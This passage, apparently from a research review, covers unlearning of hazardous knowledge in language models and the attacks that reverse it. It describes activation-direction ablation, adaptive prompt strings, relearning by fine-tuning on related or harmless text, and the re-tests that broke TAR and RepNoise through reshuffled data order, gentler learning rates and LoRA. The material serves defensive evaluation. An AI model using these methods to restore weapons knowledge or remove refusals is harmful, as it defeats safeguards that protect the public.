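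The 64.7% in the table came from a different attack, which changes no weights. Łucki and colleagues ran the same hazardous questions through the original and unlearned models and averaged each model's activations at each layer. The difference between the two averages is a direction, a list of numbers describing how unlearning had shifted the model's internal state. They then subtracted the component along that direction from the activations at every layer while the unlearned model was running. Its score rose to match the original model's, with a 0.3-point lead that is well within chance. The attack involved no training, so the model can't have relearned anything, and one list of numbers per layer has little room to encode hundreds of answers.

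But this attack used the original model, which is free to download for Zephyr. A laboratory would presumably keep the original version of a weapons model classified, so outsiders would not have access to it. Łucki and colleagues also tried the attack without the original model, comparing the unlearned model's activations on hazardous questions with its activations on harmless text. RMU's score then reached 52.5% or 54.6%, depending on the harmless text. At the higher score, the model could still draw on about three quarters of its original hazardous knowledge.

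The string in the table's last row came from an improved version of the automated search that had failed against RMU in the original WMDP paper. In this adaptive attack, the researchers changed what the search optimizes so that RMU's noise no longer disrupted it. They fitted the string on six questions, and it then worked across the whole test. The earlier attack had failed because of its search method, and the knowledge was still in the model.

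High multiple-choice scores did not always come with usable answers. With some of the highest-scoring strings, the RMU model wrote barely readable text, and with others it wrote fluent, confident answers that were often wrong. Hu and colleagues had seen the same mismatch between scores and answer quality.

NPO was the most robust method overall, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign of deeper unlearning. But it also reduced general performance more. The NPO model scored 52.1% on MMLU, five points below the RMU model. Training on ten biology questions still restored about 70% of the original model's knowledge.

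### Splitting the removed facts in two

Deeb and Roger built their test around the difference between teaching and recovering. They began with a strict definition of removal. Take a question that nobody could answer by reasoning, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights of the trained model, and U the unlearning procedure. The information is gone if

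$$I\big(U(\theta); Y\big) = 0$$

The left side is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, even someone with unlimited skill who examined the unlearned weights could only guess the year. Nobody can calculate it for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack.

One test of unlearning uses facts that don't help predict one another, split at random into a part T and a part V. The developer unlearns both. The attacker then fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and tests it on V. If unlearning taught the model to withhold such facts in general, training on T should undo this, and the model should recover the facts in V too.

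The main experiments used Llama 3 8B. T had 628 facts and V had 157. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack and the test used multiple-choice questions, so that a method couldn't succeed by suppressing one format. The researchers tested RMU, gradient difference, and training on deliberately wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on material it was meant to keep. Their main measure is

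$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

The original model gets the same training because practice with the question format alone can raise a score. Dividing by the original model's result cancels that effect.

In a hypothetical example, an unlearned model answers 30% of the questions in V. After training on T it answers 63%, and the original model answers 70% after the same training. The recovery rate is 0.63 / 0.70, or 90%. This slightly overstates the attack's success, because a model guessing at random among four options would still get 0.25 / 0.70, or 36%. Subtracting the 25% for guessing from both scores gives 0.38 / 0.45, or 84%.

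For knowledge that Llama 3 had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was above 88% for every unlearning method. This knowledge covered the years of twentieth-century events, school and university subjects from MMLU, and biology and cybersecurity from WMDP. The attack worked even in the MMLU version, where T and V came from different groups of subjects. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. When RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the material to be kept to 25%, leaving the model close to useless, training on T still restored a high score on V.

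The result depends on V being impossible to guess from T, so Deeb and Roger filtered the WMDP questions. They removed questions that tested a skill, because practising a skill on one question helps with others. They also removed any question that a text-comparison model rated as too similar to another, and checked the closest remaining pairs by hand. This left 785 of 3,260 questions.

They also paired random names with random years of birth, so that a model could not work out the years without having seen them. After training on T, a model that had never seen the pairs scored at most 31.2% on V. Chance is 25%, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, and 31.2% was the best of many attempts, so training on T taught the model almost nothing about V.

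They ran that direct check only on the invented birthdays. For the real facts, the case against guessing rests on the filtering and on common sense, since knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't reveal when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. That seems good enough for dates but is less certain for biology, where two questions can share no words and still depend on the same principle.

The attackers also held four fifths of the removed facts, far more than most people seeking nuclear secrets would have. The researchers chose the learning rate and the stopping point using accuracy on V, which a real attacker couldn't measure without knowing some of the answers. These choices make sense for a test of what the weights contain, but they make the 88% a poor forecast of what a foreign laboratory would get. The ten biology examples used by Łucki and colleagues are closer to what an outsider would have.

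Other researchers have since obtained similar results with the split. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to Llama 3.1 8B and then trained the model on 80% of the facts.

| Held-out facts | Original model | After RMU | After training on the other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
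| Years of events | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% |

After a correction for guessing, the attack recovered about nine tenths of the original knowledge of cybersecurity and of dates, and a little under two thirds of the knowledge of biology. It recovered much less from models treated with some of the newer unlearning methods in the same paper.

A low recovery rate would be harder to interpret than a high one. Correct answers to held-out questions show that the facts were in the model's weights, but wrong answers could mean either that the facts are gone or that the attack failed to reach them. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the network, so that recovering the facts in T doesn't help recover those in V.

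They tested a mild version of this worry. They trained the birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, then froze that half and did the unlearning only in the second half, so the facts had to remain intact. They also made the model keep other, similar birthdays, which forced it to hide specific people's dates. The unlearned model correctly answered 35% of the questions on hidden birthdays, and the attack quickly raised this to 83%.

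A weapons laboratory could run the split test on its own model, since it has all the documents, but it would be hard to find facts that don't imply one another. Much of weapons design follows from shared physics, and a physicist who knows several parameters of a device can often estimate another. Deeb and Roger say that, for the same reason, their method can't test the removal of a skill at all.

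### Does the text need to be on the same subject?

Hu and colleagues found that relevant text helped models relearn what they had unlearned. On WMDP, fine-tuning on background text restored knowledge, but nonsense text did not. On BLUR, a 2025 benchmark from an overlapping group that sorts relearning texts into high, medium and low relevance, more relevant texts restored more knowledge. If only text about the unlearned topic could restore it, a company that sells fine-tuning could refuse suspicious requests, and an outsider with no relevant documents would have little to work with.

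Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, dispute BLUR's finding that relevant text restores more unlearned knowledge. They point out that BLUR trained models once through each text, so longer texts gave more updates. BLUR also measured recovery at one fixed point, although recovery rises and falls during training. When they gave every text the same number of steps and took the highest recovery score during training, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. When the unlearned subject was Harry Potter, even lorem ipsum, the dummy Latin used as filler, restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

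Some researchers think the form of the relearning sentences matters more than their topic. To test this, they had Llama 2 unlearn ten TOFU authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names with two relearning sets. One set asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the target questions. After unlearning with 50 steps of gradient ascent, the second set brought the names back within a few steps, while the first recovered none, even though some of its questions contained the missing names.

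Their explanation is that unlearning mostly suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" and had less effect on the name that follows, so fine-tuning on the same phrase restores both. In support, they found that the model's loss rose faster on the stock phrase than on the name during unlearning. When they reworded the forget set in many different ways before unlearning, this gap closed and fine-tuning no longer restored the names.

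TOFU's questions follow rigid templates, which makes this effect unusually easy to find there. On WMDP, the more relevant texts also resembled the test questions more closely in form, so the benchmark can't separate the effects of relevance and form. Still, an attacker who doesn't know a secret may know well what a technical report looks like. If similar form is enough for relearning, a filter that searches fine-tuning requests for dangerous subjects would miss the attack.

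### Why so little training is enough

Several explanations are in circulation, and they overlap.

One holds that unlearning acts on internal features that many facts share. Xiao and colleagues recorded Llama 3.1's activations on forbidden text and looked for the directions in which they vary most. A few directions accounted for most of the variation. Gradient ascent had changed the model mainly along these, and a relearning attack often reversed more than 90% of the change there, but much less of it along the minor directions, which differ more from one passage to the next. In a simplified mathematical model, they derive the share of the change that an attack reverses along direction k:

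$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here σ_k² is the variance of the activations along direction k, T is the number of attack steps, and c is a constant. In a hypothetical example where cσ_k²T is 3 for a major direction, the attack reverses 95% of the change. For a minor direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack reverses 3%.

This would explain why facts in T bring back facts in V, and why biology text can revive knowledge of computer security. The derivation assumes that the attacker's text varies along the same major directions as the forbidden text, which is plausible for text on a similar subject but less obvious for dummy Latin. Xiao and colleagues also altered an unlearning method to avoid the 32 most dominant directions. After the attack, the model scored 31.6% on held-out cybersecurity facts, compared with 36.9% when the method avoided 32 middling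 directions and 37.6% when it avoided 32 random ones. These differences fit the explanation, but each test used only a fifth of an already small set of questions, so a gap of five or six points can easily be due to chance.

Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 to memorize long lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" kept recurring, then applied unlearning to remove the lists. They retrained it on the lists only up to the word "Anthony". The model became more likely to generate "Mark" next, although the retraining text did not contain "Mark". Unlearning had made both names improbable but had not removed the association between them.

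Stronger links were easier to relearn. When the pair had occurred seven times, 17 steps of retraining brought it back in all 100 tests. With three occurrences it came back in 23, and with one occurrence in none. If this carries over to real documents, a secret that appears once in the training data may be much safer than one that a laboratory repeats in every report, but the important facts are likely to be the repeated ones.

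Another explanation is that unlearning makes only a shallow edit, adding a small mechanism that suppresses the knowledge without erasing it. The evidence for this is strong in the case of RMU. Łucki and colleagues fully reversed the unlearning by removing directions at only the three layers RMU had modified, and removing them at layer 7 alone raised the score to 56.7%. They also undid much of RMU's effect by deleting 0.9% of the weights.

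Shallowness explains less about other methods. For NPO, removing the direction at any single layer gave at most 38%, so NPO's effect seems to be spread through the network. Gradient difference isn't confined to a few layers either, yet Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88% from it, which suggests that an edit can be easy to reverse even when it changes most of the model.

The last explanation concerns how the loss changes with the model's weights. Unlearning moves the weights to a point where the loss is low. If that point is a sharp minimum, meaning that the loss rises steeply around it, a small change to the weights in any of several directions is enough to raise the loss again. The two-weight network from the first section, with one weight at zero and the other at 1,000, is at such a minimum.

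According to Xiao and colleagues, Fan and colleagues built a defence in 2025 on the idea that models relearn easily when unlearning leaves them at a sharp low point in the loss landscape. The defence looks for wide, flat low points instead. If sharpness were the main cause of relearning, flattening should reliably slow it. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, the defence only sometimes narrowed the gap between the scores before and after an attack, and it often harmed the model's other abilities. This is evidence that sharpness doesn't fully explain relearning, though the defence may also have failed because it flattened the landscape too little.

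### Facts learned early and facts added late

In many of these experiments, researchers fine-tune a model on invented authors or random birthdays so they know exactly what it has learned, and then remove that information. Weapons knowledge in a public model comes instead from pretraining, the model's original training on a vast amount of text. If unlearning works differently on the two kinds of knowledge, results from one may not apply to the other.

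Deeb and Roger found a large difference between facts learned in pretraining and birthdays they had added by fine-tuning. On the birthdays, gradient difference and training on wrong answers brought the recovery rate below 35%. Guessing alone gives at least 25% on that measure, so the attack recovered little. Only RMU still had a high recovery rate. They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial, easily reversed changes to a model, and they warn that tests on added facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is.

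Their evidence comes from a single dataset. In an earlier version of the paper, a few names mistakenly appeared twice with different birthdays, and the attack recovered the information. After they replaced the duplicates, it mostly didn't. A result that depends on a few duplicate names is a narrow basis for a general rule. Some facts added by fine-tuning are also harder to remove. Hu and colleagues recovered book titles they had added this way, and Yoon, Hong and colleagues recovered authors' names.

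The objection might even help the weapons laboratories, which built their shared model, Chandler, by training a finished public model further on their own data. If they add classified files in the same way, those files will be added late in training, as the birthdays were, and may be easier to remove than WMDP's biology. But the birthdays were isolated facts about people who had no other connection to the model's existing knowledge. A weapons document is full of physics and engineering already covered in pretraining, and the new facts would connect to that knowledge at many points. Nobody has published a split test on facts of this kind added in this quantity.

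## Tamper-resistant training and the tests that broke it, 2024–2025

The unlearning methods of early 2024 did nothing to prepare a model for further training, which is probably one reason a little fine-tuning could reverse them. In August 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), from the Center for AI Safety and several universities, tried including fine-tuning attacks in the defence's training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they called the method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) and reported that it withstood thousands of fine-tuning steps. Another group then broke the defence by rerunning some of the same attacks with the training examples in a different order. In the later conference version of the paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) claimed resistance to only hundreds of steps.

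### How TAR works

TAR has two stages. The first, Random Mapping, is ordinary unlearning and resembles RMU. It assigns a fixed random vector to each token and trains the model to align its activations at every layer with the vectors of the input tokens when the text is hazardous. Alone, this is about as fragile as the older methods. In the 2025 version, fine-tuning attacks on a model protected only by Random Mapping raised its WMDP biology score from 27.3% to an average of 61.6%.

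The second stage borrows from meta-learning, in which researchers look for starting weights that let a model learn new tasks quickly. TAR looks for starting weights that make one subject hard to learn. A simulated attacker fine-tunes the model in an inner loop, and the defender adjusts the model in an outer loop. One round goes like this:

1. The program copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps on hazardous text, using an attack drawn from a small set.
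2. Every few steps, it tests the copy on hazardous passages that the attacker is not training on. It calculates which change to the weights would make the copy's predictions on them less informative.
3. It averages these changes over the whole attack.
4. It calculates a second change that would preserve the model's performance on ordinary text.
5. It discards the copy and applies both changes to the model itself.

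Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 such rounds on Llama 3 8B. In symbols, the outer loop looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta); F')\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; R)$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of simulated attacks, attack(θ) is the model after one of them, and F′ is the part of the forget set that the attackers never train on. The retain loss combines the ordinary training loss on harmless text R with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text. The two λs are the weights of the tamper-resistance and retain terms. In the biology experiments, the first was four times the second.

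For L_TR, TAR uses entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is highest when all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary are equally likely, which gives a value of log(128,256), or about 11.76. TAR trains the model so that its entropy on hazardous text stays near this maximum throughout the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this worked better than flipping the sign of the attacker's own loss, as in gradient ascent. With the flipped loss, the model learned to make the attacker's loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but the loss was low again later in the attack.

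One difficulty is working out how a change to the starting weights would affect the result of 64 training steps. An exact calculation is impractical for eight billion weights. TAR therefore writes the attacked weights as θ′ = θ + Δ and treats the attacker's change Δ as fixed, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{TR}}(\theta + \Delta) \approx \nabla_{\theta'} L_{\text{TR}}(\theta')$$

In words, the program finds the direction in which the attacked copy's weights should move, then moves the original model's weights in that direction.

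This training takes far more computation than an attack. The 750 rounds contain 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, equal to 48 real attacks of 1,000 steps each, and the defender's own calculations add to the computation. Tamirisa and colleagues used eight NVIDIA A100 chips and named larger models as an unsolved problem. They also found that longer simulated attacks gave longer protection, so a defender with more computing power could achieve more resistance.

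### What its makers found

For the 2025 version, Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biology model in 26 ways and the chemistry and cybersecurity models in 24 ways each. They varied the training text, the learning rate, the batch size and the optimizer, which is the rule for turning gradients into weight changes. Two attacks on each model used LoRA instead of training all the weights. They ran each attack three times, for 500 steps each time, and averaged the results.

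| WMDP subject | No defence, after attacks | RMU, before → after | TAR, before → after | Other MMLU subjects, before and after applying TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

These averages are far better than RMU's, but general knowledge scores fell by 8 to 13 points. The protected model could still learn harmless subjects. Fine-tuning the biology model on economics texts raised its economics score by five points and its hazardous biology score by only two.

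But the biology average of 35.2% combines 18 attacks that left the model close to chance, at about 25.5% on average, with eight after which it scored between 43% and 68%. The best attack used LoRA and, after a correction for guessing, recovered about 95% of the undefended model's knowledge. An attacker needs only one method that works and could find it in the paper.

Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged the LoRA failures and expected that future work could easily fix them. An attack that mixed harmless and hazardous text had already broken an earlier build, so they had added a short version of it to the simulated attacks. The score after the full-length attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Developers can therefore use TAR to train resistance to a known attack, but only if they find the attack before releasing the weights.

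### RepNoise

Another defence from 2024, RepNoise (short for representation noising), protects a model's habit of refusing harmful requests. Domenic Rosati and colleagues, who designed it, said that it removes information about harmful material so that fine-tuning cannot easily recover it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, give its loss as

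$$L = L_{\text{retain}} - \alpha \, L_{\text{forget}} + \beta \, \text{KL}\big(p(z \mid x) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first two terms amount to gradient difference, with ordinary text as the retain set and harmful questions and answers as the forget set. In the third, z is the model's activations on a harmful text x, and KL measures how far their distribution is from random noise. Minimizing KL makes the activations look like noise at every layer.

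Rosati and colleagues reported that after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, the protected Llama 2 model still refused more than 90% of the harmful questions in their test. They acknowledged that a high enough learning rate would break the defence.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested RepNoise and found little benefit. After fine-tuning on a different harmful dataset, the RepNoise model gave harmful answers 74.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary Llama 3 chat model. The two started from different base models, so this comparison is rough. The version of TAR designed to protect refusals did somewhat better, at 63.9%.

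### The same attacks, run again

Qi and colleagues, from Princeton and Google, first published their re-tests of TAR and RepNoise in December 2024. They attacked the original teams' released models using only fine-tuning, the kind of attack both teams had studied.

In their simplest experiment, Qi and colleagues changed only the order of the training examples. Fine-tuning usually shuffles the examples into an order set by a number called the random seed. RepNoise's official code had shuffling switched off, so every run of an attack was identical. They switched it on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates that Rosati and colleagues had used, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one.

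They did the same with three of the attacks on TAR's biology model, using code from Tamirisa and colleagues, who had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the five new runs, so the original measurements were real. But the best run of each attack scored above 60%, which after correcting for guessing is at least three quarters of the original model's knowledge.

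The results also depended on the fine-tuning software. Both groups of developers had written their own. When Qi and colleagues switched to a widely used program from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, the attacks worked better and more consistently. RepNoise then gave about as much protection as no defence at all.

They also found mistakes in the original RepNoise tests. The attack program had trained the model partly on padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long, and this probably weakened the attack. In addition, 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to build the defence and to attack it, which makes it hard to tell how the defence would do on new questions.

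### Why TAR's protection was so uneven

Qi and colleagues found that in the first few steps of the attacks TAR had resisted, the gradients were enormous and the attacker's loss jumped. They suspect that these gradients changed the weights so much that the model broke. To check this, they started the fine-tuning more gently and lowered the learning rate towards the end. The loss then fell smoothly, and the attack recovered most of the biology score every time with no noticeable extra computation.

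The two-weight network from the first section, f(x) = a · b · x, shows how this could happen. Suppose the attacker trains b to correct an error in the output, using half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate η. With a held fixed, each step multiplies the error by

$$1 - \eta \, a^2 x^2$$

If x = 1 and a = 1,000, setting η to one millionth makes the factor zero, and a single step removes the error. With η ten times larger, the factor is −9, so the error grows ninefold at every step. A tester who tried only the larger learning rate would conclude that the network could not relearn, though one step at the smaller rate would be enough. Real networks are much more complicated, but Tamirisa and colleagues' own results are consistent with this example. Two of the attacks that beat TAR used a much lower learning rate than the simulated attackers had, and both brought the biology score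 to about 60%.

Another experiment by Tamirisa and colleagues suggests that the attacks their model resisted were badly damaging it. When they skipped Random Mapping and used only the second stage, the model's score on hazardous biology fell from 47.3% before any attack to an average of 35.5% afterwards, even though most of the attacks trained it on biology. They also noted that when an attack failed to restore hazardous knowledge, the model's other abilities were usually poor afterwards. They considered this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem.

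All of these results could occur with the knowledge still in the model, and a further test indicates that much of it was. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model, using the gentler start, only on biology text from its retain set, which the defence was supposed to leave alone. The hazardous biology score largely recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues had tried the same text with an abrupt start and got 24%, which is chance level. An AI model had sorted the biology passages into the forget and retain sets, so a few relevant ones may have slipped into the retain set, but they could hardly explain a recovery across more than a thousand questions.

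With RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore most of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. This result is weaker evidence about whether RepNoise removed the knowledge, since a model can know how to answer a question and still refuse.

For someone trying to recover nuclear secrets with only public text to train on, the retain-set attack is the most relevant of these.

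### Prompt format and damage to other abilities

The first TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released had a weakness that could be exploited without fine-tuning. It scored at chance when evaluators used WMDP's standard prompt and compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format, let the model write its answer freely, and had GPT-4o or a person identify which option it had chosen. The score rose above 45%. Adding only the special token that normally begins a text to the standard prompt raised the score from 24.0% to 39.8%.

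Tamirisa and colleagues released a corrected model in October 2024, and changing the format no longer helped. But this model often answered harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with gibberish. Qi and colleagues measured the damage with perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to another language model. The perplexity was 3.8 for the original Llama's answers to such questions, 5.0 for the first TAR model's and 16.4 for the corrected model's.

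They also tested abilities that the makers had not measured:

| Test | Original Llama 3 8B | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics problems | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming problems | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests obeyed (lower is better) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

Tamirisa and colleagues had measured the loss of ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When the model had to write out solutions, it often produced nonsense, and it solved fewer than one in twenty school mathematics problems. That would make it of little use to a weapons laboratory that wanted to share a model for its skill at physics. The model also obeyed more harmful requests of other kinds, perhaps because the tamper-resistant training had overwritten some of its earlier safety training.

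### From thousands of steps to hundreds

The two versions of the TAR paper describe the same algorithm, but they differ in how they tested it and what they claim.

| | August 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning resisted, according to the abstract | "thousands of steps" | "hundreds of steps" |
| Attacks on the biology model | 28 | 26 |
| Length of each attack | 1,000 steps, or 5,000 for two of them | 500 steps |
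| Average biology score after attack | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| Abstract's verdict on tamper resistance | "a tractable problem" | "progress on tamper-resistance is possible" |

The average score rose only slightly because Tamirisa and colleagues had also made the attacks shorter. In an appendix to the 2025 version, they confirm Qi and colleagues' finding that the result of a 1,000-step attack depends on the order of the examples, and they trace their original result to a software fault. The tool that supplied the training data had replaced their chosen seeds with a default one, so their test attacks used only orders from the simulated attacks that the model had been trained to resist.

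With the fault fixed, they repeated a 1,000-step attack five times. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in every run, then varied between runs. They saw the same 500-step plateau in nearly all their other attacks, so they limited their claim to 500 steps.

They also explain why the first model was weak to different prompts. The general instruction data in the retain set contained a significant amount of material from the forget set, so TAR was training the model to keep some of the knowledge it was supposed to lose. They cleaned the data and trained new models with the same settings.

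The reply was candid, and the group had made the re-tests possible by releasing its models and code. The smaller claim still needs qualifying, because in the 2025 version's own results, six of the 26 attacks raised the biology score above 50% within 500 steps.

### Other independent tests

Sarah Zhang's MIT master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), reached a similar conclusion. She attacked TAR both by training all of the model's weights and by training only a small set. Models with TAR resisted better than models without it, but the same attack succeeded from some random starting points and failed from others. Zhang calls this a critical security risk because a single success is enough for misuse.

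Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, ran a broader test, trying eleven attacks on leading methods for removing harmful abilities. Five worked through the model's input, and six altered its weights or activations. Fine-tuning could easily undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps.

They also found that a model's resistance to different attacks followed a few common patterns, so its results on some attacks helped predict its results on others. This suggests that a few well-chosen attacks may reveal more than dozens of close variants. The success of tampering attacks also predicted, and tended to overestimate, the success of new prompt-based attacks. Even a company that never releases its weights can therefore use tampering tests as a cautious estimate of what a clever prompt might extract.

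### Why makers' own tests overstate durability

People who test their own defence are badly placed to notice certain mistakes, even when they act in good faith. The TAR and RepNoise teams both described the attacks they had in mind and admitted some failures, and nothing suggests they were trying to mislead anyone.

Developers testing their own defense have little reason to look for a flaw that weakens the attack, because it gives them the result they hoped for. An outsider whose attack fails will suspect the attack and try to fix it. This probably helps explain why the fixed data order and the padding mistake went unnoticed until someone else ran the code.

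A defence's developers also choose the test attacks, which tend to resemble the ones they trained against. Of the 28 attacks on biology in the first TAR paper, 20 were ordinary fine-tuning on one dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, the most effective method, so it had little influence on the average. Qi and colleagues argue that a security test should report the worst result, and that researchers should design some attacks around how the defence works. Their attack with a gentler start is one such adaptive attack.

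An average also hides how much an attacker gains from repetition. If one run succeeds with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If an attack works only one time in five, an attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Qi and colleagues estimate that one of their 1,000-step attacks takes just under 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, which is roughly an hour on a single modern AI chip. A hobbyist could easily afford ten attempts.

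An attacker looking for an unknown secret would still have to work out which run had succeeded. With TAR, though, failed attacks caused a jump in the attacker's own training loss and left the models bad at ordinary tasks as well, so the attacker could discard those runs without knowing any of the secrets.

Qi and colleagues allow that such defences may still require more effort from attackers in some cases, or stop ordinary users from removing a safeguard by accident. They suggest a comparison with safes, for which one common rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Developers of a defence for open weights could make a similarly narrow claim, naming the attacks and the amount of computation it covers. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves wrote that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, and that it should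 only supplement other protections.

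## New removal methods designed against relearning, 2025–2026

TAR trained a model against 48,000 steps of simulated fine-tuning, but some attacks still defeated its protection. From 2025, several groups tried methods that need less compute and avoid simulating whole attacks. They looked for properties of an unlearned model that make relearning easy, such as the shape of the loss around its weights, and tried to change those properties directly.

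### Flattening the loss

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, tried to keep unlearning from ending at a sharp minimum, where a small change to the weights undoes the forgetting. At a flatter minimum, an attacker has to change the weights much more to restore the removed knowledge.

To find wide plains, Fan and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which other researchers had developed to help ordinary models do better on new data. Applied to unlearning, it gives a min-max objective:

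$$\min_\theta \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \rho} L_{\text{forget}}(\theta + \delta; F) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; R) \Big]$$

Here δ is a small change to the weights and ρ is the largest change allowed. The inner part is a search for the allowed change that most undoes the forgetting, and the outer part selects weights for which even that change has little effect. Fan and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which developers train a model on the inputs most likely to fool it.

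An exact search for the worst δ would be slow, so SAM takes a single step of length ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest:

$$\delta \approx \rho \, \frac{\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\|}$$

It then calculates the gradient at that worse point and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Each step therefore requires two gradient calculations for the forget loss, where ordinary unlearning requires one. TAR simulates dozens of attack steps for each update to the model.

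The two-weight network from the first section, f(x) = a · b · x, illustrates the goal of SAM. Let the forget loss be half the squared output, with x = 1. When a is 1,000 and b is zero, the loss is zero, but moving b by 0.01 produces an output of 10 and a loss of 50. When both weights are zero, a change of the same size produces an output of at most 0.00005. The SAM objective is therefore much lower for the second pair of weights.

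The objective ranks the two networks correctly, but gradient steps may take a very long time to move from one to the other. When b is 0.01, the gradient is 10,000 on b and 0.1 on a, so training keeps pulling b back to zero and hardly changes a.

Fan and colleagues reported that SAM and several other ways of smoothing the loss consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and on MUSE, a benchmark about removing copyrighted text. Smoothing also helped against prompts designed to get around the unlearning.

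Later tests by others were less favourable. When Xiao and colleagues added SAM to NPO and ran the split-facts test, the attack restored most or all of the original score. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (September 2025) lists the same combination among methods that sacrifice either general ability or the unlearning itself. It proposes PRISM, a min-max method that also builds on SAM and uses a probe to guide the training. Both groups of researchers were promoting a competing method, so they had some reason to judge this one harshly.

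The results don't necessarily contradict each other. Fan and colleagues set out to stop attacks that use a small number of forgotten examples, whereas Xiao and colleagues trained on four fifths of the facts for up to 100 passes. SAM protects a neighbourhood of radius ρ, and an attacker who keeps training will eventually leave it.

### Moving further from the original weights

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues studied how far unlearning moves a model from where it started in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025). They used small image classifiers, which they could retrain from scratch in about three hours without the data to be forgotten. Such a retrained model is the standard comparison for unlearning, and language-model researchers almost always lack one.

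The main model was ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, trained on the 50,000 small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Ordinary ones would not have tested forgetting, because a classifier recognizes them correctly whether or not it was trained on them.

After unlearning, several methods reduced the model's accuracy on the forgotten pictures to about 50%, close to the retrained model's score. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned on the retain set alone, which contains none of those pictures. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for some methods. The retrained model's accuracy did not change, so learning the pictures afresh cannot explain the rise.

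A standard privacy test, which predicts whether a picture was in the training data, did not detect the problem. For SCRUB, one of the methods whose models relearned almost perfectly, the test scored 51.6%, and random guessing would score 50%.

The fragile methods had all barely moved the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the original and unlearned weights, and found that methods that moved the weights further generally resisted relearning better. They also blended the original model with other models in varying proportions and measured the mixtures' accuracy. Accuracy collapsed partway between the original and the retrained model but not between the original and a SCRUB model, so the original and SCRUB models were still in the same low-loss region.

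They built three methods on this. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by training it on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg rewards distance directly, with a loss of roughly this form:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; R) - \gamma \, \|\theta - \theta_0\|$$

where θ₀ is the original model's weights and γ sets how strongly to push away from them. The third, CBFT, tries to raise the loss halfway between the two models. It was less effective on CIFAR-10, perhaps because it created a barrier without moving the weights very far.

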